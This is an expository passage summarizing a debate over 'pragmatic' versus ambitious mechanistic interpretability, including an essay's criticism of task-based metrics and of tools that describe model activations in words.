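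Some researchers think this change of priorities is a mistake. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thinks the outcome was entirely foreseeable. Supporters of the ambitious programme can now also cite Goodfire's evidence that many neurons are legible, which suggests that the tools caused part of the difficulty.

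*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the new approach measures success. If interpretability has to compete on practical tasks with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. The essay also criticizes tools that describe activations in words, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the tool may describe reasoning that never took place.

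That criticism is especially important for claims about logic. A tool might report that a model is inferring Q from P. That report would be easier to read than any circuit, but researchers would still have to change P inside the model and see whether Q changed too.
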